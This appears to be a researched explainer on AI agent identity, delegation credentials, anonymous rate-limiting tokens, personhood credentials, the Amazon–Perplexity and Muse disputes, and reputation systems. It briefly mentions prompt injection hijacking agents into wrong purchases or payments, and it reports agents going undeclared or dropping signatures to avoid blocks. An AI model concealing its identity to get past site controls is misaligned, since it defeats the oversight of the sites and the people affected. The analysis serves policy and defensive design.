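If Ana's token allows one pair of boots for up to $150 before six o'clock, a shop can refuse an order for forty pairs, even if an attacker has taken over Ezra through prompt injection. A stolen token is also useless after six. But these limits wouldn't stop an order for a $140 pair in the wrong size.

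Limits are harder to write when the errand is vague. South and colleagues separate *resource scoping*, which restricts the files, accounts and tools an agent can use, from *task scoping*, which restricts what it can do with them. Conventional software can enforce a list of permitted files, but nobody can easily turn "plan my holiday" into such a list. Ezra could ask Ana to approve anything the list doesn't cover, but people who get too many of these requests tend to approve them without reading them. Cloudflare and its partner Tools for Humanity also object, according to Biometric Update, that agents usually ask for broad permissions and get them, and that customers may prefer an agent with no limits to one that keeps stopping.

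If Ana later disputes the purchase of the boots, the shop can produce the delegation token it stored with the order. Her signature shows what she allowed, and the reference to her user ID token leads to the identity provider, which can look up the account. The token may also include an address for audit records, where the shop can log what Ezra did. These records may still not identify a person, because South and colleagues accept an email account as the link to the user. Stronger proof of identity would help a court, but the identity provider would have to know more about Ana.

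The chain is also harder to follow if Ezra hires another company's agent to compare prices. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) explains that existing tokens suit a single organisation's systems and a few handovers. They don't let the shop properly check authority that one agent has passed to another. Another draft, *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), deals with operators that might misstate what the user asked for. Before the agent starts work, the user signs the permission along with a hash of the operator's instructions, and the signed permission is recorded in a log that nobody can alter.

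Delegation tokens can reveal a lot about the customer. South and colleagues suggest including a summary of the agent's goal, so that a site can direct it to the right page. Flanagan gives the example of someone who needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline would learn much more from reading those instructions than from seeing only page visits.

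One remedy is *selective disclosure*, in which Ana shows a site only part of a signed record, such as the spending limit without her name. South and colleagues see this as an advantage of another standard, Verifiable Credentials, which also makes it harder for a central identity provider to log every site she visits. They expect a mix of Verifiable Credentials and OpenID Connect to be the most practical, because far more software already supports OpenID Connect.

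### Four levels of identification

On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* introduced Trusted Agent Delegation, a proposal that sites ask for more identification only as the risk rises. Tools for Humanity, which runs the identity service World ID, is a partner. The table applies the proposal's four levels, as Biometric Update describes them, to Dev.

| Level | What the bank receives | What it can do about Dev | How Dev could return |
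|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier for the user | Ban Ezra, and all four clients with it | Use another agent |
| Session | An identifier for one session with one copy of the agent | Block that session | Start a new session |
| Account | An identifier from the operator or another company that lasts across sessions | Block Dev's account in every session | Open another account |
| Unique | An identifier from an outside body that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID | Block Dev whichever agent or account he uses | Use someone else's identity |

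When a purchase is disputed, the shop wants to know which client placed the order. At the session level, it can give Ezra's operator the session identifier, and the operator can look up the client. At the account level, the shop can also see whether the same client has disputed orders before. At either level, the shop learns the client's name only if the operator provides it.

To stop the bank and the shop from combining their records of Ana, Ezra's operator could give each site a different identifier for her. The bank would still recognise Ana whenever she came back, which is all it needs to treat her differently from Dev.

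Cloudflare already offers its customers something close to account-level blocking, in early access. A site can block a hashed user ID, which stops one account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent.

The proposal also requires operators to act against the user responsible when a site reports abuse, much as email companies act on reports of spam. This could help even at the "nothing" level. The bank can report when the password guesses arrived, and Ezra's operator can search its logs for the client who was guessing passwords at that time. Cloudflare plans to ask operators for evidence that they act on abuse reports before it lists them as verified, but it has not said when it will start.

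Operators have a commercial reason to deal with people like Dev, because they could otherwise lose their verified status. They would also need a way to handle mistaken reports, or Ana could lose her account because of a site's error. The public seems to expect operators to take responsibility. Biometric Update cites a survey of 2,026 American adults by the fraud-prevention firm SEON, in which 65% said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud.

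According to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, the principle behind the proposal is that a site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable someone who comes through an agent just as if they had come directly. But people who visit directly often don't identify themselves. A shop that demanded a government ID from Ana's agent, Ezra, while letting anyone with a browser look around, would treat her worse for using an agent.

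Tools for Humanity also has an interest in how often sites ask for the highest level, because World ID is one of the credentials that would satisfy it. Cloudflare had not named the other members of the coalition when Rijo wrote. The proposal mainly concerns agents that run in the cloud, where the customer reaches the site through an operator.

### Limiting a customer without recognising them

The bank doesn't need a lasting identifier if it only wants to limit how many requests each client makes. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) starts with Privacy Pass, an IETF protocol that gives each user a fixed supply of single-use tokens. It would work as follows for Ana and Ezra.

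1. Ana logs in to Ezra's operator, which allows each customer 100 tokens an hour.
2. The software acting for Ana picks a random number and *blinds* it, which means disguising it with a second random number. It sends the result to an issuer.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number and returns it. Ana's software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and the signature together form a token.
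4. Ezra presents the token to the bank with a request. The bank checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the number before. After 100 requests, Ana has to wait for the next hour's tokens.

A toy version of the RSA signature method shows how the issuer can sign a number it hasn't seen. The issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign a number, it raises the number to the 7th power, divides by 33 and uses the remainder as the signature. To check a signature, anyone can cube it, divide by 33 and see whether the remainder is the original number.

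Ana's software picks 17 and disguises it by computing 17 × 2³ = 136. Dividing 136 by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, so the software sends 4 to the issuer. The issuer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, and returns 16. The software divides 16 by 2 to remove the disguise and gets 8. The bank can check that 8³ = 512 leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33, so 8 is a valid signature on 17.

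The issuer saw only 4 and 16. Even if the bank later shows the issuer 17 and 8, the issuer can't tell that this token was Ana's, because other numbers could have produced the same 4. For example, Ben's software could have picked 5 and disguised it with 20. Real keys are more than 600 digits long, so nobody can work out the secret number from the published ones.

| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden |
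|---|---|---|
| Operator, as the party that limits the supply | Ana's account and how many tokens she may have | Nothing in the token links it to Ana, even after she spends it |
| Issuer | That a customer within the limit wants a token | The number in the token and where Ana uses it |
| Bank | That the request comes from someone within the limit | Which client sent it, and whether two requests came from the same client |

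If Ezra runs in the operator's cloud, however, the operator can see Ana's activity despite the tokens, and her only protection is the operator's own rules. The tokens do protect her from the bank and the issuer, though the bank could still recognise her if she logs in or enters her card number.

Single-use tokens have practical drawbacks. The software has to exchange about 500 kilobytes with the issuer for every 1,000 RSA tokens, and a customer can't safely use one token at two sites. The bank also can't cancel Dev's remaining tokens after it notices an attack.

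Cloudflare therefore discusses two kinds of *anonymous credential*, which a customer can use repeatedly without revealing that it is the same credential each time. An Anonymous Rate-limited Credential (ARC) allows a fixed number of uses, including several at once. An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) carries a balance that the site can reduce after each request. The customer then gets a new credential with the updated balance.

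With an ACT, the bank could start each client with 100 credits and charge one credit for an ordinary request and 20 for a wrong password. Dev would run out after five wrong guesses, while Ana could carry on. The bank could also refuse to return a new credential after a request that was clearly an attack. Either way, it would stop Dev without learning who he was.

The balance has to stay hidden too. Otherwise the bank could give Ana an unusual balance, such as 947, and recognise her by it on her next visit. Her software sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that proves a fact to the bank without revealing anything else. To show that a balance of 12 isn't negative, for example, it proves that the hidden amount can be written as a sum of binary place values (8 + 4 + 0 + 0), which is impossible for a negative balance.

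In Cloudflare's tests, the server spent nearly five times as long on each ARC request as on a request using the faster kind of single-use token, counting both issuing and checking. Issuing an ARC good for 1,000 uses took 1.35 milliseconds, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 of the tokens. But checking each use of the ARC took 0.74 milliseconds, compared with 0.057 for a token.

ARC and ACT also require the issuer and the site to share a secret key. A credential from Cloudflare would therefore work only at sites that use Cloudflare, unless engineers adopt a version that anyone can check, which takes more computation.

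Anonymity rules out some kinds of accountability. Rescorla and Barnes say their anonymous system can't support lists of banned users or audits of a bot's behaviour. It does support a limit for each user, which is useful when an operator has many customers but only a few visit a particular site. A limit on the whole operator would then be far too high to stop one abusive customer. For a disputed order, a shop would still need the payment details or a delegation credential.

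### Letting another site vouch for the user

These limits fail if Dev can open a hundred accounts and collect tokens through each one. Mozilla (2026) argues that a limit has to be tied to something scarce, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an account that takes some work to maintain. It is developing a system called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Cloudflare, Google and others, which lets one site vouch for a user to another site without revealing who the user is.

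Suppose Ana subscribes to a VPN service, which hides her IP address. The service can act as an *Anchor* and give her browser single-use tokens called *Endorsements*. When she visits a shop, her browser exchanges an Endorsement for a *Credential* from the shop's *Moderator*, which sets the shop's limits and could be the shop itself or a company that serves many shops. The Credential holds a hidden balance that rises when she behaves well and falls when she doesn't.

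The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts vouched for Ana, but not which one. The Anchor's name could reveal a subscription she would rather keep private, and a list of all her Anchors might be distinctive enough to identify her. For a similar reason, each site can have only one Moderator.

Hiding the Anchor makes it harder to set the limits. The Moderator can't trust a customer with a ten-year-old account more than one with a new phone number, because treating them differently would reveal which Anchor each had used. Everyone has to start with the same access, at a level safe for the weakest Anchor. A careless Anchor is also hard to find. Mozilla suggests that users' software send encrypted reports, which would let a Moderator calculate how much abuse came through each Anchor without seeing which one any user chose.

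An AI agent could use PACT in two ways. Ezra could carry Ana's own Credential, so that any bad behaviour would count against her balance, or Ezra's operator could become an Anchor and vouch for all its customers. If Dev's Credential came from a Moderator that covers many banks, his guesses at one bank would reduce his access to all of them, and none of them would know his name.

Mozilla presents PACT as an alternative to systems that depend on approved hardware, such as Apple's Private Access Tokens, which have used a manufacturer's assurance about the device since 2022. With PACT, each Moderator could choose its own Anchors, so people wouldn't have to buy a particular brand of phone. But Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* warns that the power to vouch for people may still end up with a few large companies. It also notes that PACT doesn't establish what an agent working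 on its own is allowed to do.

When Cloudflare and its partners announced PACT on 22 June 2026, they had not released anything that sites could use. Two weeks later, Jackson and Meunier (2026) submitted *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* to the IETF, a draft with the same Anchor and Moderator roles as PACT. The draft is meant for open systems in which independent parties play these roles. In November, Cloudflare said it would help refine MoLE and deploy it as the standard matured.

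### One credential per person

Dev can buy a second subscription if a site blocks his first, so the site needs a way to recognize him as the same person. In 2024, Adler and colleagues proposed *personhood credentials*, which let someone prove to a site that they are a real person without saying who they are. An issuer would check each applicant, perhaps in person or against a government record, and give them only one credential. Each site would see a different pseudonym, which would stay the same on every visit. A bank could then block Dev's pseudonym permanently, and he couldn't return by opening another account with Ezra.

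South and colleagues suggest combining these credentials with delegation. A discussion site that wants only human members could then admit an agent if it belonged to a verified person. The personhood credential would show that a person is behind the agent, and the delegation credential would show that they had authorised it.

But Dev would pass a personhood test as easily as Ana, so passing doesn't show that someone is a good customer. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) makes the general point that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". A personhood credential is useful to the bank because each person can get only one. That limit applies to each issuer separately, though, so a bank that accepted five issuers might have to block Dev five times.

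A banned user could also borrow a credential from a relative or buy one from a stranger. The seller risks losing access to the bank if the buyer misbehaves, but this won't deter someone who never planned to use that bank. Getting around a ban then costs as much as another person's credential. At $20 each, 1,000 fresh starts would cost an attacker $20,000, which might be too much for sending spam but not for breaking into bank accounts.

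Theft is worse for the victim. If malware copies Ana's credential, the thief can act in her name at any site that accepts it, and sites may then ban her. She can replace a stolen card, but under a strict one-per-person rule the issuer has to cancel the old credential before giving her a new one. The privacy protections also make theft harder to notice, because no one can compare her activity across sites and see that she seems to be in two places at once. Issuers could require frequent renewal, though this would be a nuisance, especially in person.

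A credential is only as reliable as the check behind it. Biometric Update quotes Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity as saying that World ID has more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person. Sada also says that AI can eventually fake any evidence that starts out in digital form, and that it has sometimes defeated new checks within 12 months. His company sells an alternative to such checks, but his warning applies to any issuer that relies on uploaded documents and selfies.

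Trusted Agent Delegation's "unique" level raises a more serious privacy problem than Adler and colleagues' design because it gives each user the same identifier on every site. Ana's pharmacy, employer and bank could use that identifier to combine their records of her. A separate pseudonym for each site would prevent this and still let each site enforce its own bans. But one bank could not use these pseudonyms to warn another about Dev, so sites that want to share warnings have a reason to prefer the more intrusive single identifier.

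Other groups want to establish personhood without a worldwide database of people's faces or eyes. According to LF Decentralized Trust's *ToIP and DIF Announce Three New Working Groups*, the First Person Project combines personhood credentials with *verifiable relationship credentials*, an idea that dates from January 2025. Relationship credentials record connections between people, which could form a network of trust with no central owner. Drummond Reed, who works on the standards, thinks their most important use may be letting people delegate authority to personal AI agents.

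## Why would an operator declare its agents if declared agents get blocked?

Signed requests, delegation credentials and anonymous tokens work only if operators choose to use them, but using them makes an operator's agents easier to recognise and therefore easier to block. Smith (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, said the core of the dispute was Perplexity's decision not to identify its agent in the user-agent string. Amazon had already told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store, and could have used the string to block them.

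### When silence pays

In an invented example, an operator earns $1 each time its agent finishes an errand, and sites catch and block one in five undeclared agents. The table gives the operator's average earnings per errand.

| | Site admits declared agents | Site blocks declared agents |
|---|---|---|
| Operator declares its agent | $1.00 | $0 |
| Operator stays silent | $0.80 | $0.80 |

The operator earns more if it declares its agents at sites that admit declared agents and leaves them undeclared at other sites. If it has to treat all sites alike, it should declare its agents only when more than 80% of its errands are at sites that admit declared agents.

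A penalty for not declaring agents lowers that figure. If the operator loses another $1 each time a site catches its undeclared agent, the agent earns an average of $0.60 per errand, and declaring is more profitable once more than 60% of errands are at sites that admit declared agents. If those sites also offer declared agents something extra, such as a quicker checkout worth $0.25 per errand, the figure falls to 48%.

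But an operator can often decide site by site whether to declare its agents, and a quicker checkout at one shop gives it no reason to declare them at another that would block them. At the second shop, only the penalty for being caught gives it a reason to declare. Because that shop catches only one undeclared agent in five, the penalty would have to reach $4 to make hiding unprofitable. If the shop caught half of them, $1 would be enough.

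OpenAI's Dots already behave somewhat like this, because they stop signing their requests when a customer moves an errand from the cloud to the customer's own computer. If a site blocks a signed Dot, the same agent may soon return without a signature.

Declaring has another disadvantage for the operator, because a customer or shop with a complaint then knows whom to blame. Loosemore (2026), in *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?*, suggests liability as one reason Muse does not declare itself. Loosemore runs a website that tells people in Britain when the council will collect their bins, with a separate interface for AI agents. In September a friend asked Muse to look up a collection date. Muse used the ordinary web pages and did not declare itself, although the site was open to agents. This was a single test, but it suggests that Muse went undeclared by default, not only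 on sites likely to block it.

### Amazon and Muse

Meta launched its AI assistant, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove the Amazon store from the app, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September. Bishop (2026) broke the news that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use, but they could still shop there themselves.

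Amazon's objections to Muse were partly about security. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon complained that Meta had never said Muse would use the store, that Muse did not identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta had already said that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that Muse asks the customer before taking sensitive actions and that a second agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends online.

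Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It told reporters that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which are one place where it can influence what people buy. Perplexity made a similar point in its own dispute with Amazon. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's remark that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's adverts. Amazon also has its own shopping agents, including one that buys from other companies' shops. It says this agent identifies itself and that brands can opt out, so it is at least asking Meta to follow the rules it says it follows.

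Meta's agent Muse didn't declare itself, but Amazon still blocked it. Muse is fairly easy to spot because nearly all its requests come from cloud addresses. Declaring itself probably wouldn't have helped. Amazon argued that a shop should be able to refuse even an agent that operates openly, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was already declaring its cloud agents by signing their requests.

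### The banks

Several large US banks and brokers announced restrictions in October. An article in the National Law Review gives the details for four of them.

| Company | Date (2026) | Rule for outside agents | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | They may not log in with a customer's password | Reading balances and other data through approved services |
| Citigroup | 16 October | They may not log in or make transactions | Limited reading of data through approved services |
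| Charles Schwab | 16 October | It blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | It is developing connections for reading data but not moving money |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November | Customers use them at their own risk | Agent use, which the bank can limit or end at any time |

The approved services are *open banking* providers such as Plaid, which pass account data to other apps with the customer's permission. An agent that uses one can see that a bill is due but can't pay it.

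JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that outside agents were too risky for clients and the bank, and that there could be thousands of "rogue agents", according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. The banks worry most about shared passwords, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password can do everything the customer can. It also gets around *multi-factor authentication*, an extra check, such as a code sent to a phone, meant to confirm that the customer is present. A fraudster could then take over the agent through prompt injection and redirect a payment.

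Critics point to the banks' cheap deposits. The average US current account pays about 0.1% interest, or $10 a year on $10,000, while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%, or $330 to $500. Few people move their money every time a better rate appears, but an agent could do it automatically. This could cost banks $47 billion a year, by one estimate. A consultant warns in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* that banks could also lose contact with customers who open an AI app instead of the bank's.

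JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash. According to The Paypers, it forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest. So the bank does not object to software that moves deposits if the bank itself runs the software.

There was little evidence of harm when the blocks began. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* found that the reports did not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents even though it had seen no rogue ones on its systems. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reported that Schwab's chief executive put blocked attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week, although Schwab can count only the agents it recognises.

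Shared passwords are a real security risk, whatever other motives banks have, and a bank doesn't have to wait for losses before acting. But a permission that lets an agent pay one named bill, up to a fixed amount, would remove much of that risk. JPMorgan says it wants secure connections for agents but has given no date for letting them act on accounts. Until a bank offers such a permission, an agent that uses the approved route can only read data, while one that logs in without declaring itself can do much more if the bank doesn't notice.

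### What declared agents could get in return

In October, Meta and the customer-service company Sierra announced a protocol that offers more, called the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes how it would work. The agent identifies itself on a company's site and can begin as a guest, which is enough to ask about stock or returns. If it needs the customer's account, the customer signs in and decides whether it may only read the account or also change it. The company decides whether the agent should use its web pages, a special interface or the company's own agent.

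PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports that OpenAI, Visa and 33 others have joined as design partners. In a demonstration, Muse used Poppy to get a mortgage preapproval letter for an executive of the lender Rocket within moments. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that some of the banks that block agents are also helping to design Meta's official way for agents to gain access. When Poppy's developers announced it, they had not yet published the first version of the specification.

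Agents already get better access at some companies through *connectors*, links that let an agent search a shop's stock or place an order without clicking through its pages. According to Search Engine Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean*, Muse launched with dozens of connector partners and access to Shopify's whole catalogue. It uses a browser on other sites. A connector benefits both sides, since the agent makes fewer mistakes and the shop knows the order came from an agent. But it requires an agreement between two companies, which a small operator may struggle to get.

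Some security companies already penalise agents that don't declare themselves. Fingerprint's *How to Detect Meta’s Muse AI Agent Traffic* explains that the company labels Muse a "bad" bot only because it does not declare its identity. A site that blocks everything with this label would block Muse, however well it behaved.

Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October, without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that few requests carried a signature by the end of the month. The change came three weeks after Amazon's block and three days after Sierra wrote about Poppy. The timing suggests that pressure from Amazon contributed, but Meta may have been planning to sign requests anyway. The banks' announcements came too late to have caused the change.

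### Websites and payment services as enforcers

Chan and colleagues' plans for agent IDs rely heavily on the companies that agents deal with. A shop or payment service can refuse to serve an agent without an ID, so the operator has to provide one if it wants the agent to be useful. Nobody has to track down the operators of agents without IDs or take them to court. Payment services are in a particularly strong position because most purchases need one. Visa already registers agents for its own protocol and could in principle require registration for every purchase by an agent.

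This gives operators a reason to declare their agents only if companies let those agents in. Amazon and the banks have asked agents to declare themselves, but they also turn away agents that do. If most sites did the same, an ID would mainly help sites decide which agents to block.

Shops would also have to recognise the agents that break the rule. PYMNTS found that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify AI-driven traffic. Even shops that can recognise undeclared agents may not want to turn them away, because they earn just as much from those agents' purchases as from anyone else's. If one shoe shop insists on IDs and its competitors don't, the agent can buy the boots from a competitor.

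Payment services may not be able to enforce the rule for the shops. Stripe announced that its Link wallet lets Muse pay directly at more than a million businesses. For any other shop, Link issues Muse a single-use card number for the purchase the customer approved, and the shop doesn't need to have joined any scheme for agents. Stripe knows the buyer is Muse, so it could require an ID before issuing the number, but a customer could get around this by giving an agent their ordinary card. A payment service also can't enforce the rule on an agent that never buys anything, such as the one that broke into the Medicare portal.

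Enforcement also gives large companies another way to exclude competitors. Amazon and JPMorgan both run their own AI tools, so a rule that sounds like a safety measure could protect those tools from competition. One test would be whether they hold outside agents to the same requirements as their own.

### The law on undeclared agents

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's store. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had accessed customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*.

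The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the ban on 4 August. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the customer's computer. When the customer turns on the agent, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The court therefore decided that the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool, and that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity. The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

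The ruling does not give operators a general right to send undeclared agents. The court limited its decision to the facts before it and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other ways. Meta might also fare worse under the same reasoning, because Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud and a court could find that Meta, and not only the customer, had accessed the site.

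The judges also noted that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. But the people who agreed to those terms are Amazon's customers. If Amazon enforces the terms by closing accounts, it punishes those customers, while the company that chose not to declare its agent loses little.

The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In the latest ruling, on 1 December, a federal judge dismissed part of the new complaint but let Amazon continue with its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). No court has reached a final decision on the case.

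European Union law requires some AI systems to disclose that they are AI, but this probably doesn't cover an agent that only uses a website. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. An agent that phones a hotel in Paris to book a room would normally have to make clear that it is an AI. If the same agent fills in the form on the hotel's website, it deals only with the hotel's software, so the duty probably doesn't apply.

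Even on the telephone, Article 50 doesn't require the agent to say who operates it or whom it is working for. The article also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, which might cover a message the agent writes to the hotel, but not its clicks. The law therefore requires much less than a principle that a group of large banks published in 2026, which Loosemore quotes. The banks want everyone involved in a purchase to know when an agent is helping and on whose behalf.

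Legislators could also require sites to give declared agents better access. In October 2024 the US consumer finance regulator issued a rule requiring banks to share customers' data, free of charge, with outside companies the customers authorised. Bank trade groups sued, and a federal court blocked enforcement. In August 2026 the regulator sent a revised proposal for government review. The regulator had yet to settle who counts as a customer's representative and whether banks can charge for access. The answers could determine whether an agent has a legal right to use the approved route.

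### Who pays when an agent sends the wrong amount?

Suppose Ana gives Ezra her banking password and asks it to pay a $90 bill, but it sends $900. In the US, a federal rule, Regulation E, limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers out of their accounts. But a transfer usually doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the password to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. The bank could therefore argue that Ana authorised the $900 payment by sharing her password.

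Two banks have written this argument into their contracts. Wells Fargo's new terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer and disclaim any duty to monitor what the agent does. From 1 January 2027, JPMorgan's digital banking agreement will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own.

These terms may not decide every case. The law behind Regulation E doesn't let customers sign away the protection it gives them, so a bank can't make a transfer authorised just by calling it authorised. If a fraudster used prompt injection to make Ezra send the money, Ana could argue that the fraudster had made the transfer and that she had never given him anything. Regulators have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

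Ana could also try to recover the money from Ezra's operator. Meta covers Muse's users for up to $1,000 a claim for problems with purchases, such as loss or damage, but a mistaken bank transfer is a different kind of loss. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that Bank of America is working on liability rules with the companies that develop agents. The bank's chief executive wants a person to authorise any transfer out of an account.

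Because Ezra logged in as Ana, the bank's record wouldn't show which of them had typed $900. Ana would need the operator's logs to show that she had asked for $90.

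## When does a reputation keep an agent honest?

A bank deciding whether to let the AI agent Ezra move money would want to know how Ezra has handled other customers' payments. A reputation system could supply that information. It could also give Ezra's operator a reason to be careful, because the operator would gain or lose business depending on Ezra's record. But the operator loses that reason if it can escape a bad record by changing its name, which is called *whitewashing*.

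### What a new name has to cost

Suppose an agent does one job per period, earning $1 if it does the job honestly or $5 if it takes the payment and delivers nothing. Its owner values a dollar next period at 90 cents today, perhaps because the owner may have left the market by then. Honest work is worth $1 + $0.90 + $0.81 and so on, which adds up to $10.

If the agent can never change its name and nobody hires a known cheat, cheating earns $5 once and nothing afterwards, so honesty is more profitable. In a second case, the owner can buy a new name for a price F, and customers treat newcomers like everyone else. Here h is the earnings from honesty, g is the earnings from cheating, δ is today's value of a dollar received next period, and V is the value of being in the market next period.

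- Honest work is worth h + δV.
- Cheating and buying a new name is worth g + δ(V − F).

The owner keeps V either way, so it cancels out. Honesty pays if

F ≥ (g − h)/δ

In the example, (5 − 1)/0.9 is about 4.44, so a new name has to cost at least $4.45. If names are free, cheating pays whenever it earns more than honest work. The $10 of future business doesn't deter the owner from cheating, because the owner can still earn it under a new name.

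A new name has to cost more if some cheating goes unnoticed. If customers detect only half of it, the owner needs a new name half as often, so the minimum price doubles to about $8.89.

### The burden on honest newcomers

Customers can make a new name less attractive, without charging for it, by treating newcomers worse. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) gives examples from the early web. A seller on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. When two strangers traded playing cards, the one without a reputation had to send their card first.

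In the example above, six unpaid trial jobs would be enough to deter cheating. But an honest newcomer has to do them too, which cuts the value of joining the market from $10 to about $5.30.

Friedman and Resnick asked whether a community could avoid this burden. In their model, many players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the history of every name, but players can change their names for free. In each round, some players leave and new ones replace them.

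Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large community with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than making newcomers "pay their dues", which means that established players cheat newcomers some of the time and newcomers have to put up with it. Cheating could also be deterred if everyone stopped cooperating as soon as anyone cheated, but then a single vandal, or someone who pressed the wrong key, could end cooperation for the whole community.

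The loss grows with turnover. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95, and if a fifth leave, to about 0.89. This is a problem for short-lived agent IDs. If Larder's agent gets a new ID every four hours and sites judge it by that ID alone, it's always a newcomer.

Distrust also does harm that the model leaves out. Friedman and Resnick describe an online group of about 400 parents of premature babies who discovered that one member had deceived them. Many parents stopped posting, and the group began checking that members had premature babies, which put off some newcomers.

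### One owner posing as many customers

Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) list two threats to reputation systems besides whitewashing: poor or dishonest feedback, and Sybil attacks. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities, for example to write good reviews of its own agent.

John Douceur analysed this problem in 2002. If no authority checks who people are, a system can only test identities by making each one do something that takes resources, such as solving a puzzle. This works only if everyone has similar resources and takes the test at the same time. Otherwise, someone with a thousand computers can pass as a thousand people, and someone with one computer can pass as several by taking the tests one after another. Anyone who can rent cloud computers can easily get around such a test.

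A reputation system can instead give more weight to reviews from agents with good records. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) develops this idea for networks in which people download files from strangers' computers. It works as follows for agents that hire one another.

1. Each agent i counts its good experiences with agent j and subtracts the bad ones. EigenTrust treats a negative result as zero.
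2. It divides these totals by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The result, cᵢⱼ, is the share of i's trust that goes to j.
3. The system starts with a few agents it already trusts, such as those belonging to its founders. Each agent repeatedly passes its score on to the agents it trusts, in proportion to those shares, while a fraction a of all trust goes back to the starting agents.

The new scores are

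t(new) = (1 − a)Cᵀt(old) + ap

Here t is the list of scores and C is the table of shares. Cᵀ is that table with its rows and columns swapped, so that multiplying by it adds up the trust each agent receives. The list p gives the starting agents' shares of the returned trust. The system repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

Suppose A is the only starting agent and a is 0.2. A has had three good experiences with B and one with C, while B and C have each hired only A. In the first round, A passes 0.6 to B and 0.2 to C, and the remaining 0.2 goes back to A. The scores settle at the values in the middle column. C then creates a Sybil called D, and C and D praise only each other.

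| Agent | Score before the attack | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A (starting agent) | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| D (C's Sybil) | – | 0.17 |

C has nearly doubled its score without doing any more work. If a were 0.1, C would overtake B. If a were zero, C and D would end up with all the trust, because trust would flow to them from A and never leave. But if A had never had a good experience with C, both C and D would score zero, however highly they rated each other.

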